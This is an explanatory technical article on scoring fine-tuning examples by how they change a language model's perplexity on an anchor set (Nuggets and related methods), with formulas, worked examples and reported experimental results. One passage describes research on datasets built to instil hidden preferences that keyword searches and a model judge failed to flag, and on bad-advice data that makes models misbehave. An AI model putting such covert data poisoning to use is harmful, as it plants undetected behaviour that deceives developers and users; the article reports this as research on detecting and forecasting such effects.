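# Scoring training examples by their effect on the perplexity of an anchor set, compared with influence functions and gradient-based attribution

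## Training examples, anchor sets and what a score should predict

Anchor-set scoring estimates how much a single training example, called the candidate example, would help a language model. It measures how the candidate changes the model's predictions on a fixed collection of other examples, called the anchor set (also the predefined task set, validation set, holdout set or target set in some papers). Developers use these scores to pick a small, useful part of a large dataset. Researchers use closely related scores to trace what a model has learned back to the text it learned from.

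The best-known version is Nuggets, which Li, Hui and colleagues (2023) proposed in *One-Shot Learning as Instruction Data Prospector for Large Language Models* as a way to choose fine-tuning data without training on it first. Nuggets places a candidate example in the model's prompt and checks whether the correct answers to the anchor questions become more probable. An older family of methods estimates the same kind of effect from the model's gradients, usually with more computation.

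### Loss and perplexity

A language model takes a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and assigns a probability to every token that could come next. To measure how well it predicts a given text, one takes the probability it gave to each token that actually came next, converts each to a negative logarithm, and averages. That average is the loss. For a document *d* of *T* tokens, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, write it as

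$$L(d) = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t} \log p(x_t \mid x_{<t})$$

Perplexity is the exponential of the loss.

Suppose a reference answer has three tokens and the model gives them probabilities of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.125. The negative natural logarithms are 0.69, 1.39 and 2.08, so the loss, which is their mean, is 1.39 and the perplexity is 4. This is equivalent, on average, to choosing among four equally likely tokens at each step. If training on a candidate example raises the probabilities to 0.5, 0.5 and 0.25, the loss falls to 0.92 and the perplexity to about 2.5. A score is meant to predict this kind of drop, averaged over many anchors.

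Lower perplexity does not guarantee more correct answers. If a model gives the right token a probability of 0.40 and no other token more than 0.35, its top choice is right. A model that gives the right token 0.45 and a wrong one 0.50 has lower loss, but its top choice is wrong. Veličković, Barbero and colleagues (2026) prove in *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* that, for a class of Transformer models, if a model predicts some sequence accurately and confidently, there is another sequence that it gets wrong at very low perplexity. They also show that a more accurate model can have higher perplexity than a less accurate one if its confidence has grown faster than its accuracy.

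### Changing the weights and changing the prompt

Training changes a model's weights, the numbers that determine its predictions. The gradient of the loss on an example *z* is the direction in which small changes to the weights raise that loss fastest, so a training step moves the weights the opposite way:

$$\theta' = \theta - \eta\,\nabla_\theta\, \ell(z;\theta)$$

Here θ is the weights and η is the learning rate, which sets the size of the step. Every prediction depends on the same weights, so a step that lowers the loss on *z* also shifts the loss on other texts, up or down. In practice, training averages gradients over batches of examples, so a step rarely depends on a single example, and common optimisers also rescale the step for each weight.

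Fine-tuning applies such steps to a model already trained on a large general corpus. In instruction tuning, each example pairs an instruction with a reference answer, and developers often compute the loss only on the answer, so that the model learns to respond to requests rather than write them. Alpaca, the dataset that Li and colleagues used for their main Nuggets experiments, has 52,002 such pairs.

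In-context learning changes a model's predictions without changing its weights. A user puts one or more worked examples in the prompt before the question, and the model's predictions for the answer shift. The shift disappears when the examples are removed. Methods like Nuggets rest on the hypothesis that this shift is similar enough to the effect of training on the same examples to serve as a substitute that takes less compute.

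### The target quantity and what it costs to measure

Let *D* be the data the model will train on in any case, *A* the anchor set, and θ(*D*) the weights that training on *D* produces. The effect of a candidate *z* is then

$$\Delta(z) = L(A;\,\theta(D)) - L(A;\,\theta(D \cup \{z\}))$$

This is the anchor loss without the candidate minus the anchor loss with it, so a positive value means the candidate helps. In *Holdout-Loss-Based Data Selection for LLM Finetuning via In-Context Learning*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2025) frame data selection as adding, at each step, whichever example leaves the lowest holdout loss. For a finished model, researchers more often ask how much worse it would be without one of its training examples.

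Δ(*z*) depends on the candidate, the model and the rest of *D*. An example that repeats information already in the rest of *D* will add little. Δ(*z*) also depends on chance, because two training runs that differ only in their random seed end with slightly different losses. The effect of one example can easily be smaller than that difference.

A retraining test measures Δ(*z*) directly by training with the example, training without it, and comparing the results. This needs one baseline run plus one run for every candidate. For Nuggets, Li and colleagues considered a simpler variant, fine-tuning a separate copy of the model on each instruction. They rejected it because Alpaca would have required 52,002 fine-tuned models and because they expected a model trained on a single example to change erratically.

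Measuring each example's effect by retraining the model without it takes many runs, even in a small experiment. *LoRIF* (Li, Le and colleagues, 2026) picked 50 of 1,024 text sequences at random and measured how leaving out each one affected GPT2-small, a model with 124 million parameters. It repeated everything with 50 random seeds to average out the noise, which brought the total to 2,550 training runs. Covering all 1,024 sequences would have taken 51,250 runs, and the same protocol on Alpaca about 2.6 million. Searching for the best *subset* is harder still, because the number of possible subsets doubles with every added candidate.

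Researchers therefore use retraining only to check estimates, and they limit how much of it they do. Some remove whole groups of examples at once. Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026), in *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, ranked a dataset of 5,900 examples by score, removed the top or bottom fifth, and retrained 12 times per condition. Others give the finished model one more training step on an example and measure how much the target prediction changes. Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining*, call this one-step score a "tail-patch". Yu and colleagues avoid retraining by fine-tuning models on invented facts, so that the models could have learned the answer only from the documents the researchers wrote.

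For scoring candidates in bulk there are three cheaper routes:

- Put the candidate in the prompt and see whether the anchor answers become more probable; the golden score in Nuggets is the share of anchors for which they do.
- Compare gradients, on the reasoning that if the candidate and the anchor pull the weights in similar directions, a step on one should lower the loss on the other; influence functions add a correction for the curvature of the loss.
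- Expose the model to the anchors and re-score the candidates, either by placing the anchors in the prompt, as Zhang and colleagues do, or by training on the text of interest, as Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues (2026) do in *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization*.

### Selecting, explaining and forecasting

People want estimates of Δ(*z*) for different reasons, and the reasons make different demands.

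Someone selecting training examples from a pool of candidates needs only the order of their scores, and errors on individual examples partly cancel when the selection runs to thousands. Overlap is a bigger problem, because ten near-copies of a good example may all score well even though the tenth adds almost nothing once the other nine are included.

Explaining a trained model's output means finding the training examples responsible for it. *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining* (2026) points out that the examples that did most to shape a model are not necessarily the best ones to select for its further training. If the model has already learned a fact from them, it may have little left to learn from them.

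A training example can be "responsible" for a model's answer because it states the fact or because training on it makes the answer more likely. Chang and colleagues compared these two meanings in 2024 by asking an 8-billion-parameter model for thousands of facts and searching 19.6 million Wikipedia sentences for the sources. BM25, a standard keyword-matching formula that ignores the model, put a sentence stating the fact among its top ten results for 77% of the facts, compared with 50% for their gradient-based method, TrackStar. But when they trained the model for one step on each retrieved sentence, TrackStar's choices raised the probability of the right answer by an average of 0.90 percentage points and BM25's by 0.41. Sentences matched to the fact by the dataset's automatically generated labels raised it by 0.52 points. These results favor BM25 for checking whether the training data support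 a claim and TrackStar for finding examples that will change the model's answer.

The LoRIF experiments showed a similar split between relevance and effect on a newer model, OLMo-3-7B. Retrieval by similarity of internal representations found examples that looked more relevant than those found by LoGRA, an established gradient method (2.83 against 2.49 on a five-point scale), but they had only about a quarter of the one-step effect. LoRIF did better than both methods on both measures, so relevance and effect need not conflict.

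The most demanding use is forecasting how a model will behave after training on a dataset, before doing any of that training. The forecast has to get both the direction and the size of the change right, so a ranking is not enough, and behaviour may not follow the loss. Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *From Data to Behavior*, tried this on innocuous-looking datasets built to instil hidden preferences. Their method averages a model's internal activations over the dataset and adds the result to the model's activations while it answers test questions. In one case, fine-tuning raised the rate at which a model named Ronald Reagan as its favourite leader from 9.4% to 98.4%. The forecast was 22%, even with the intervention strength that gave the best result. That is a poor estimate of size but a useful warning, since keyword searches and a language-model judge flagged nothing. In another case,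 the method forecast that the rate for New York City would rise to 83%, but it fell from 75.8% to 3.4%.

A method can be better at recognising bad data without being better at predicting its effect. Paulo and colleagues fine-tuned a model on an even mix of good and bad advice, which makes models give harmful answers on unrelated subjects too. WildGuard, a harmfulness classifier, distinguished good advice from bad with an AUC of 0.9998 (1 is perfect separation and 0.5 is chance), compared with 0.9171 for influence scores. Yet filtering by WildGuard changed the model's misbehaviour no more than filtering by influence did. When all the advice was bad, removing the fifth that WildGuard rated most harmful made no significant difference, while removing the most influential fifth cut the rate of misaligned answers from about 45% to 40%, so some harmful examples evidently do more damage in training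 than others.

*DATE-LM* (Jiao, Pan and colleagues, 2025) tested attribution methods on data selection, toxicity filtering and tracing facts, and found that no method was best overall. In some of these applications, simple baselines matched or beat the attribution methods.

### Pruning by an example's own perplexity

One popular method also uses perplexity but has little else in common with anchor-set scoring. In *Perplexed by Perplexity*, Ankner, Blakeney and colleagues (2024) trained a small reference model of 125 million parameters on a random part of a pretraining corpus and computed its perplexity on each remaining document. They kept only the documents in one perplexity band (lowest, middle or highest) and trained a much larger model on those.

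Filtering documents by their own perplexity uses no anchor set. A document's perplexity measures how hard it is for the reference model to predict, while Δ(*z*) measures how training on the document changes predictions on *other* texts. A page of random characters and a page of dense legal argument can both have high perplexity, but only the legal argument is likely to teach a model anything. The best perplexity range to keep also depends on the corpus. The high-perplexity half worked best on the Pile, which covers 22 varied domains, and the middle half worked best on Dolma, which is mostly web text.

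Earlier work on the same kind of pruning, by Marion, Üstün and colleagues (2023), in *When Less is More*, had judged the resulting models by their perplexity on test data. Ankner and colleagues checked that yardstick against average accuracy on 33 question-answering tasks, scaled so that guessing scores zero. For models of 1 billion parameters the two measures moved in opposite directions:

| Corpus | Training data | Test perplexity (lower is better) | Task average (higher is better) |
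|---|---|---|---|
| Pile | Unpruned | 7.83 | 13.73 |
| Pile | High-perplexity half | 8.51 | 15.62 |
| Dolma | Unpruned | 13.53 | 13.84 |
| Dolma | Middle half | 14.33 | 15.35 |

The likely reason is that pruning shifted the training data towards general web text and away from code and scientific papers, while the test split kept the original mixture. Anyone who had used that split as an anchor set would have concluded that the pruning did harm. Scores on symbolic problem solving also fell slightly in every comparison, which the task average does not show.

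Later results are mixed. *EvoLM* (2025) reports correlations close to zero between validation perplexity and task accuracy among models after post-training, the stage that includes instruction tuning. *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (2026) reports that validation loss predicted downstream capability along a single curve, across model sizes and several ways of expanding the training data. But those were pretraining runs, and people mostly use Nuggets-style scores for fine-tuning, so the *EvoLM* result is more worrying. An anchor set of questions with reference answers is at least closer than a general test split to the tasks people care about, though how much that helps probably depends on which questions it contains.

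## Computing the score from an example placed in the prompt

Nuggets needs a pool of candidate examples, an anchor set of questions with reference answers, and a language model that exposes its token probabilities. In their main experiment, Li and colleagues drew 1,000 anchors at random from Alpaca, which also supplied the candidates. They scored the candidates with LLaMA-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model that Meta released in 2023, and then fine-tuned the same model on the examples they selected.

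### From anchor answers to a golden score

Scoring starts with the anchors alone. The model reads each anchor question together with its reference answer, and the zero-shot score is the mean log-probability that it gives to the answer's tokens:

$$s_0^j = \frac{1}{L_j}\sum_{i=1}^{L_j} \log p(a_{j,i} \mid q_j,\, a_{j,<i})$$

Here $q_j$ is the *j*-th anchor question, $a_{j,i}$ is the *i*-th token of its reference answer, and $L_j$ is the number of tokens in that answer. The score is the loss with its sign reversed, so it is negative, and a score closer to zero is better. A score of −2.00 means a perplexity of e², or about 7.4. Because the reference answer is already in the input, one run through the network (a forward pass) gives the probabilities of all its tokens, whereas having the model write its own answer would take a pass for every token.

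Nuggets then places a candidate $z_k$, both its question and its answer, in the prompt as a worked example and computes the same quantity again. The result is the one-shot score:

$$s_1^j(z_k) = \frac{1}{L_j}\sum_{i=1}^{L_j} \log p(a_{j,i} \mid z_k,\, q_j,\, a_{j,<i})$$

Published formulas order the prompt differently, so the order is worth checking when reimplementing this step. *Small Language Model as Data Prospector for Large Language Model* (Ni, Wu and colleagues, 2024) lists the anchor question first, then the candidate, then the anchor answer. *On the Feasibility of In-Context Probing for Data Attribution* (Jiao, Gao and colleagues, 2024) lists the candidate first, which is the usual layout for a worked example. The other order would put an unrelated question and answer between the anchor question and its answer.

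The golden score is the share of the *m* anchors for which the one-shot score beats the zero-shot score:

$$G(z_k) = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m} \mathbf{1}\left[\,s_1^j(z_k) > s_0^j\,\right]$$

The bracket equals 1 when the inequality holds and 0 otherwise. With 1,000 anchors, a golden score of 0.8 means the candidate made 800 reference answers more probable. A tie scores 0, but exact ties should be rare because almost any added text shifts the probabilities a little.

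After scoring every candidate, the developer ranks them and fine-tunes the model on those above a cut-off. The golden score doesn't affect training after that, so an example that scored 0.81 counts as much as one that scored 0.90. Li and colleagues used fixed cut-offs such as 0.8 and 0.85, while Ni and colleagues kept a fixed percentage from the top of the ranking. Because golden scores bunch together, raising the cut-off on Alpaca from 0.8 to 0.85 shrank the selection from 7,525 examples to 619. A fixed cut-off copied from another dataset or model could therefore keep nearly everything or almost nothing.

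Golden scores are also high overall. Only 9,542 Alpaca examples scored 0.5 or below, so the other 82% each made more than half of the anchor answers more probable. This is probably because LLaMA-7B had no instruction tuning, so any well-formed example shows it what kind of text should follow an instruction. Part of every golden score therefore probably measures how well the candidate demonstrates the general format, rather than how much its content would teach the model.

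Some individual scores that Ni and colleagues published fit this reading. One Alpaca example, which asks for a slow wedding song and gives only a placeholder for an audio file as its answer, scored between 0.07 and 0.09 across the three models they tried. Another, which asks for a sorrowful piece of music and has an empty answer, scored between 0.06 and 0.13. Both are bad training examples. But a third example, which scored between 0.03 and 0.12, asks for a search query to find the average temperature on a given day, and its answer is a sensible query of a few words. The high scorers they describe have fluent, complete answers, such as an essay on the effects of technology. A very low golden score can therefore mean that an example is broken, or only that its answer is short and unlike most anchor answers.

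### Counting improvements or averaging them

The golden score records whether each anchor improved and ignores by how much. The obvious alternative is the mean gain, which averages the changes:

$$M(z_k) = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m} \left( s_1^j(z_k) - s_0^j \right)$$

The two rules can rank the same candidates in opposite orders. Suppose there are four anchors and two candidates, A and B:

| | Anchor 1 | Anchor 2 | Anchor 3 | Anchor 4 | Golden score | Mean gain |
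|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot score | −2.00 | −1.50 | −3.00 | −1.00 | | |
| One-shot score with A | −1.95 | −1.45 | −2.95 | −1.10 | 0.75 | 0.0125 |
| One-shot score with B | −2.05 | −1.55 | −1.80 | −1.05 | 0.25 | 0.2625 |

Candidate A improves three anchors by 0.05 each and worsens the fourth by 0.10. Candidate B improves the third anchor by 1.20 and worsens the other three by 0.05 each. A has the higher golden score, 0.75 compared with 0.25, but B's mean gain is 21 times as large. A lowers perplexity over the four anchors from 6.52 to 6.44, while B lowers it to 5.02.

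Mean gain, rather than the golden score, is the direct in-context counterpart of Δ(*z*), the drop in average anchor loss. A candidate can have a high golden score and still make the anchors less predictable on average. For example, if A had pushed the fourth anchor down to −4.00 instead of −1.10, its golden score would still be 0.75, but its mean gain would be −0.71.

Counting has an advantage when a few anchors would otherwise dominate the score. B leads only because of anchor 3. Without that anchor, B's mean gain would be −0.05 and A's would be zero. Large jumps on single anchors can happen for reasons that have little to do with learning. For example, the candidate may contain the anchor's answer almost word for word, so the model can copy it. This could have happened in the Alpaca experiment, where the anchors came from the same dataset as the candidates. Short answers can also cause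 large jumps. If the reference answer is a single token, a change in that token's probability moves the anchor's score 100 times as much as the same change to one token in a 100-token answer.

With 1,000 anchors, though, one outlier matters much less than it does with four, since an anchor that jumps by 3 adds only 0.003 to the mean gain. The larger difference between the two rules is probably in how they treat specialised examples. Suppose a candidate teaches database queries, and 20 of the 1,000 anchors are about databases. If each of those gains 1.0 and the rest barely change, the mean gain is about 0.02, nearly all of it from the relevant anchors. In the golden score, those 20 anchors contribute at most 0.02 out of 1, and the rest depends on tiny shifts in the 980 unrelated anchors. Counting should therefore favour examples that help a little with everything, which is useful for building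 a general assistant but not for teaching a model a rare skill.

A developer can also choose a rule between the two extremes by capping each anchor's gain or loss before averaging. With a cap of 0.5, B still leads A in the example, by 0.0875 to 0.0125. With a cap of 0.1, A leads by 0.0125 to −0.0125. As the cap shrinks towards zero, the ranking becomes the golden-score ranking (apart from ties), because every gain counts the same and so does every loss.

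Several later methods keep the size of the change. *Subset Selection for Fine-Tuning* (2025) works with mathematical training data and measures how much placing one example in the prompt changes the predicted probability of another's answer. It computes this utility for each pair of training examples, so the examples serve as each other's anchors. Zhang and colleagues put the anchors in the prompt and measure the change in the candidate's loss. They then rescale these changes within each training batch, without a cut-off, so that the largest becomes 1 and the smallest 0, and multiply each example's gradient by its rescaled value.

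Zhang and colleagues chose this linear rescaling over softmax, a common alternative that exaggerates differences exponentially. Linear rescaling is still sensitive to outliers. If four examples in a batch have changes of 0.01, 0.02, 0.03 and 1.00, their weights are 0, 0.01, 0.02 and 1, so the first three contribute little or nothing to the training step. A win count would avoid this problem, but it would count the fourth example's large change no more than a small one.

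Wins can also be counted without prompting. Jiao and colleagues apply the same rule to one-step scores, counting the anchors whose answers become more probable after the step. How to expose the model to the candidate and how to combine the changes across anchors are therefore separate choices in designing a selection method. The Alpaca selection experiments described below all used the win count, so they cannot show which way of combining the changes selects better data.

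### The cost of scoring every pair

Nuggets avoids training during scoring, but it still takes a lot of compute because it runs a one-shot pass for every pair of candidate and anchor. For Alpaca, that makes 52,002 × 1,000 = 52,002,000 passes. The zero-shot scores do not depend on the candidate, so they add only one pass per anchor, or 1,000, for a total of 52,003,000.

Ni and colleagues get a slightly different total, 52,054,002, because they include 52,002 zero-shot passes, one per candidate. Their next sentence gives the number of passes as 104 million, which does not match this total. Running a fresh zero-shot pass for every pair would give roughly 104 million, but a sensible implementation would not do that.

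Scoring all of Alpaca takes 52 million passes, which is roughly 220 times as much computation as fine-tuning on it for three epochs (three rounds through the data). This estimate assumes that candidates and anchors both average *t* tokens. Scoring one candidate against 1,000 anchors then means reading about 2,000*t* tokens. Training on that candidate for three epochs means processing 3*t* tokens, and each takes about three times as much computation because training also computes gradients, so the total is equivalent to reading 9*t* tokens. If the candidate comes first in the prompt, the software can store the model's intermediate results for it and reuse them for all 1,000 anchors, which roughly halves the ratio.

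So scoring with Nuggets takes more compute than it saves by shortening a single fine-tuning run. It makes sense if the selected data produce a better model, or if many later runs reuse the same selection.

Most of the compute goes to evaluating the anchors, which some other methods also do for every candidate. A one-step score, for example, also needs 1,000 anchor evaluations per candidate, though with shorter prompts, after a single training step that takes little compute by comparison. Prompting is more convenient because it needs no gradients and no separate copy of the weights for each candidate. Jiao and colleagues point out that it can run through a commercial interface without access to the weights, though the interface has to return probabilities for the reference answer.

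Gradient dot-product methods compute only one gradient per example, about 53,000 for Alpaca and its anchors, and then compare the stored gradients. Each gradient takes more compute than a forward pass and a lot of memory, but there are about a thousand times fewer gradients than pairs. Whether in-context scoring takes less compute therefore depends on the number of anchors.

Scoring every pair becomes impractical for larger pools. With 1,000 anchors, Nuggets would need over a billion passes on OpenHermes 2.5, which has more than a million examples. *Rethinking Data Selection at Scale* (2024) compared selection methods on datasets such as this one but left out Nuggets because of its computing time.

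The two direct ways to reduce the compute needed for scoring are to use fewer anchors and a smaller scoring model. Ni and colleagues did both, using 100 anchors and models as small as 125 million parameters, and report a 58-fold gain in efficiency with a 1–2% loss in performance.

A third way is to test several candidates in one prompt. *Data Whisperer* (Wang, Jin and colleagues, 2025) places ten candidates in the prompt by default, followed by five questions from the same dataset. The model answers the questions, and all ten candidates receive the average quality of those answers as their raw score, which is then weighted by the model's attention to each candidate. Repeating this with different random groups gradually separates good candidates from bad ones that shared a prompt with them. On Llama-3-8B-Instruct, selection took between 3% and 25% of the time needed to fine-tune on the full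 dataset.

In their measurements, Nuggets took between 46% and 253% as long as full fine-tuning, depending on the dataset. This is far below the ratio estimated above, even allowing for their longer training of five epochs. Their version of Nuggets almost certainly used many fewer than 1,000 anchors, so these figures are not a reliable measure of the original procedure's running time.

### Results on Alpaca

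Li and colleagues fine-tuned LLaMA-7B on different parts of Alpaca and compared the resulting models on two benchmarks. The AlpacaEval win rate is the percentage of a model's answers that a language-model judge prefers to those of text-davinci-003, an older OpenAI model. In MT-Bench, a judge grades answers in two-turn conversations on a ten-point scale.

| Training data | Examples | Share of Alpaca | AlpacaEval win rate | MT-Bench score |
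|---|---|---|---|---|
| All of Alpaca | 52,002 | 100% | 25.43 | 4.83 |
| Golden score above 0.8 | 7,525 | 14.5% | 32.48 | 5.34 |
| Golden score above 0.85 | 619 | 1.2% | 28.20 | 4.87 |
| Golden score 0.5 or below | 9,542 | 18.3% | 10.96 | 4.41 |

The best model came from about 14% of the data. The table gives little support to the abstract's stronger claim that the top 1% of examples "substantially outperforms" the entire dataset. AlpacaEval has 805 prompts, so each win rate has a standard error of roughly 1.6 points from the choice of prompts alone. If we treat the results as independent, the 7-point advantage of the 7,525 examples is about three times the standard error of the difference, while the 2.8-point advantage of the 619 examples is only slightly more than one.

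On MT-Bench, the model trained on the top 1% of examples has a reported overall score of 4.87, barely above the 4.83 for the full dataset. Even that advantage is doubtful, because the model's eight reported category scores average 4.75, which is below the full dataset's score. It is fairer to say that 619 well-chosen examples did about as well as all 52,002, which is still useful for anyone who wants a short training run.

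The low-scoring examples give the clearest evidence that the ranking is informative. They outnumbered the examples scoring above 0.8, yet the model trained on them had a win rate of 10.96, about a third of the 32.48 achieved by the model trained on the examples above 0.8. A shortage of data cannot explain that gap, though differences in answer length may explain part of it. The two high cut-offs are harder to compare because the stricter one left only 619 examples, a twelfth as many. Its lower win rate of 28.20 could mean that the ranking is unreliable near the top or that there were too few examples.

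These are 2023 results on a model that is now obsolete, but other researchers have since repeated parts of the experiment. Ni and colleagues used Llama 2 7B, the next generation of the same model, for both scoring and fine-tuning. With 1,000 random anchors, as in the original, the top 1% reached a win rate of 18.63, about the same as the 18.51 for all of Alpaca. The top 10% did best, at 23.79, and the bottom half reached 17.14. The results for the high scorers match the original pattern quite well, and the best again came from about a tenth of the data. The bottom half did much less badly than the original low scorers, but it also contained many more examples with middling scores.

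Jiao and colleagues repeated the selection by golden score with 100 anchors. Their win rates are on a different level from the other two experiments, so only the comparisons within this table are meaningful:

| Golden score | AlpacaEval win rate |
|---|---|
| 0.5 or below | 56.65 |
| Above 0.5 | 62.12 |
| Above 0.8 | 61.42 |
| Above 0.85 | 62.26 |
| Above 0.9 | 51.77 |

The win rate hardly changes between cut-offs of 0.5 and 0.85, but above 0.9 it falls below that of the low scorers. Most of the improvement seems to come from leaving out the low scorers. The examples above 0.9 may have been too few or too similar to one another. Chance also affects the scores more when the anchor set is small. With 100 anchors, a golden score near 0.85 has a standard error of about 0.036, so an example above 0.9 may have scored that high only because of which anchors were used. With 1,000 anchors, the standard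 error is about 0.011.

A broader test is less favourable to Nuggets. Wang and colleagues used it as a baseline in *Data Whisperer*, on three newer models (Llama-3-8B, Qwen-2.5-7B and Mistral-Nemo, all in their instruction-tuned versions) and three datasets: GSM8K, which contains school mathematics problems, DialogSum, which contains dialogues to summarise, and BioInstruct, which contains biomedical instructions. They selected 1%, 5% or 10% of each dataset and compared the results with random selection of the same size. That makes nine comparisons per dataset:

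| Dataset | Nuggets beat random selection | Average difference in score |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 7 of 9 | +2.5 |
| DialogSum | 6 of 9 | +0.2 |
| BioInstruct | 3 of 9 | +0.5 |

Results varied widely around these averages. On 1% of BioInstruct, Nuggets did 7.2 points better than random selection for Mistral-Nemo and 5.4 points worse for Llama-3-8B. The comparison is also not an exact replication, because Wang and colleagues describe their Nuggets baseline as scoring with a fine-tuned model, whereas the original scores with the model before fine-tuning. It may matter more that each dataset, unlike Alpaca, covers one kind of task, so removing examples whose format does not fit is less useful. All three models had also already been instruction-tuned, so they had less need of examples that show what an answer looks like. If much of the golden score measures how well an example shows this, the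 score should help most with a mixed dataset and a model that has not yet learned to follow instructions, which is the setting Li and colleagues first tested.

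## Choosing the anchor set and the model that does the scoring

A candidate's golden score depends on the anchor set and the scoring model, both of which a developer has to choose. Fewer anchors or a smaller model would save compute, so researchers have mostly tested how small each can be before the selection gets worse.

### Number and variety of anchors

Li and colleagues repeated their Alpaca experiment with two sets of 100 anchors in place of the original 1,000. They drew one at random and built the other with K-means clustering. K-means turns every example into a vector, places a chosen number of centres among the vectors, assigns each example to its nearest centre, moves each centre to the average of its group, and repeats until the groups settle. Taking one anchor from the middle of each of 100 groups gives a set that covers the whole dataset thinly. These are the AlpacaEval win rates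 after fine-tuning LLaMA-7B on the examples in each range of golden scores:

| Anchor set | 0.5 or below | Above 0.7 | Above 0.8 | Above 0.85 | Above 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 from K-means | 11.91 | 25.93 | 34.25 | 25.25 | 17.35 |
| 100 random | 9.65 | 26.56 | 31.67 | 27.74 | 26.34 |
| 1,000 random | 10.96 | 28.43 | 32.48 | 28.21 | – |

In Li and colleagues' experiments, 100 K-means anchors seem to have done about as well as 1,000 random ones. The researchers conclude that the 100 K-means anchors did better, and they did at the 0.8 cut-off, with about 5,400 training examples instead of 7,500. But that lead of 1.8 points is about one standard error, and the 1,000 random anchors did better at 0.5, 0.6, 0.7 and 0.85. On this evidence, even 100 random anchors came close.

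Variety should still help, because a random sample misses some kinds of task and repeats others. If 1% of a dataset concerns chemistry, 100 random anchors have a 37% chance of including no chemistry, and 1,000 anchors have a 0.004% chance. Clustering removes most of this randomness, provided that chemistry forms its own cluster.

A clustered anchor can replace more random ones when a candidate changes the perplexity of the cluster's members by similar amounts. For 100 clustered anchors to be as precise as 1,000 random ones, about 90% of the variation in these changes would have to lie between clusters, which seems optimistic for a cluster as loose as "writing tasks". K-means also changes what the score measures, because a cluster of 50 examples and a cluster of 2,000 each contribute one anchor.

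A 2026 experiment gives a better idea of the exchange rate. Fan, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Optimsyn*, fine-tuned Qwen3-8B-Base, a model with 8 billion parameters, on synthetic medical questions, and used gradient-based scores on an anchor set to steer what the question generator wrote. They took the anchors from MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, and varied their number. Averaging their results over six medical benchmarks gives:

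| Anchors | Average score |
|---|---|
| Base model, no fine-tuning | 45.3 |
| 100 random | 46.7 |
| 300 random | 46.3 |
| 500 random | 50.1 |
| 800 random | 53.3 |
| 1,000 random | 53.6 |
| All 1,273 | 53.4 |
| 100 spread out by text similarity | 49.0 |
| 100 covering many skills | 50.5 |

The gains stop at around 800 anchors. A set of 100 anchors chosen to cover many skills, especially those where the model was weak, worked about as well as 500 random ones and closed a little over half the gap to the full set. The anchors came from the test questions of MedQA, one of the six benchmarks, so the MedQA result is not an independent test. The pattern is the same without it.

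A narrow target needs fewer anchors. *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions* (2025) used influence functions to find biased labels in data where people had chosen between two answers. Detection stopped improving at about 50 anchors for a bias towards longer answers and at about 100 for a bias towards flattery.

People who select data for a particular benchmark often use fewer anchors, because they draw only on the benchmark's published worked examples. *Let the Target Select for Itself* (2026) has 285 anchors for MMLU, a test of general knowledge, but only 9 for TyDiQA, which covers questions in many languages. *A Critical Look at Targeted Instruction Selection* (Nayak, Rodriguez-Diaz and colleagues, 2026) uses 8 for GSM8K. The golden score would work badly with so few, because eight anchors allow only nine possible scores and ranking 52,002 candidates would produce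 thousands of ties. The mean gain would at least separate the candidates.

### Quality of anchors

Anchors drawn at random from Alpaca include some of its broken examples. If an anchor's reference answer is a placeholder for an audio file, for example, candidates score higher for making that placeholder more probable, even though this doesn't make them useful training examples.

Ni and colleagues tried to fix this in SuperNUGGETS, their cheaper version of Nuggets. They scored all of Alpaca with a reward model, which is trained to predict how highly people would rate an answer, and kept the top 10,000 examples. They used the best 20 as anchors and chose another 80 from the rest with k-center greedy selection, which repeatedly adds the example farthest from everything already chosen. Unlike k-means, which picks typical members of groups, k-center selection favors outliers. Many outliers in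 a raw dataset are probably junk, so it makes sense to filter for quality first.

With Llama2-7B as both the scoring model and the model to fine-tune, the AlpacaEval win rates were:

| Anchor set | Top 1% | Top 5% | Top 10% | Top half | Bottom half |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 refined | 17.14 | 24.47 | 23.29 | 18.63 | 15.53 |
| 100 random | 12.11 | 16.27 | 18.51 | 16.27 | 19.19 |
| 1,000 random | 18.63 | 21.49 | 23.79 | 19.32 | 17.14 |

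The 100 random anchors ranked the examples so badly that the bottom half of the ranking produced a better model than the top half. In the experiment by Li and colleagues, 100 random anchors worked almost as well as 1,000. A small random set therefore seems risky. Fan and colleagues also saw noticeably more variation between random sets of 100 or 300 than between larger ones.

The refined anchors were much more dependable. Ni and colleagues tested three scoring models with five selection sizes from the top of the ranking, and the refined anchors beat the 100 random ones in all 15 comparisons, by an average of 3.2 points. Against 1,000 random anchors, the average difference was almost zero, so the 3-point lead in the top-5% column is not typical. The experiment can't separate the effects of quality and variety because the refinement changed both.

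*Towards Understanding Valuable Preference Data for Large Language Model Alignment* (2025) has a formal argument for why bad anchors matter, in terms of gradients. If a share η of the anchors is corrupted, the average anchor gradient is a mixture of a clean part and a noisy part:

$$g_v = (1-\eta)\,g_c + \eta\,g_n$$

A candidate's score depends on how well its gradient $g_i$ lines up with $g_v$. The score therefore equals what clean anchors would have given plus an error, whose typical size is proportional to both η and the length of $g_i$. Candidates with large gradients get the largest errors, positive or negative. Because selection takes only the top of the ranking, it picks the ones whose errors happened to be positive.

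The golden score limits this damage somewhat, because each anchor can contribute at most 1/*m*. If the corrupted anchors respond at random, they pull every golden score towards 0.5 and make the ranking noisier without favouring any candidate. Corrupted anchors that share a flaw are worse, because they consistently raise the scores of candidates with the same flaw.

### General anchors, targeted anchors and what both leave out

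The score reflects a harm or skill that is absent from the anchors only to the extent that a candidate's effect on it correlates with its effect on the anchors. For example, if the anchors are about recipes and history, a clear, well-formatted candidate that teaches a model to write insecure code may score as well as a harmless example in the same style. A developer who cares about a particular behaviour has to include anchors that show it.

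Ivison, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Large-Scale Data Selection for Instruction Tuning*, measured what general anchors can miss. They selected data by how similar a model's internal representations of candidates and anchors were, rather than by perplexity, but the choice of anchors raises the same problem. One anchor set consisted of examples from the seven benchmarks they later tested on. Another came from Arena Hard, a collection of difficult user requests.

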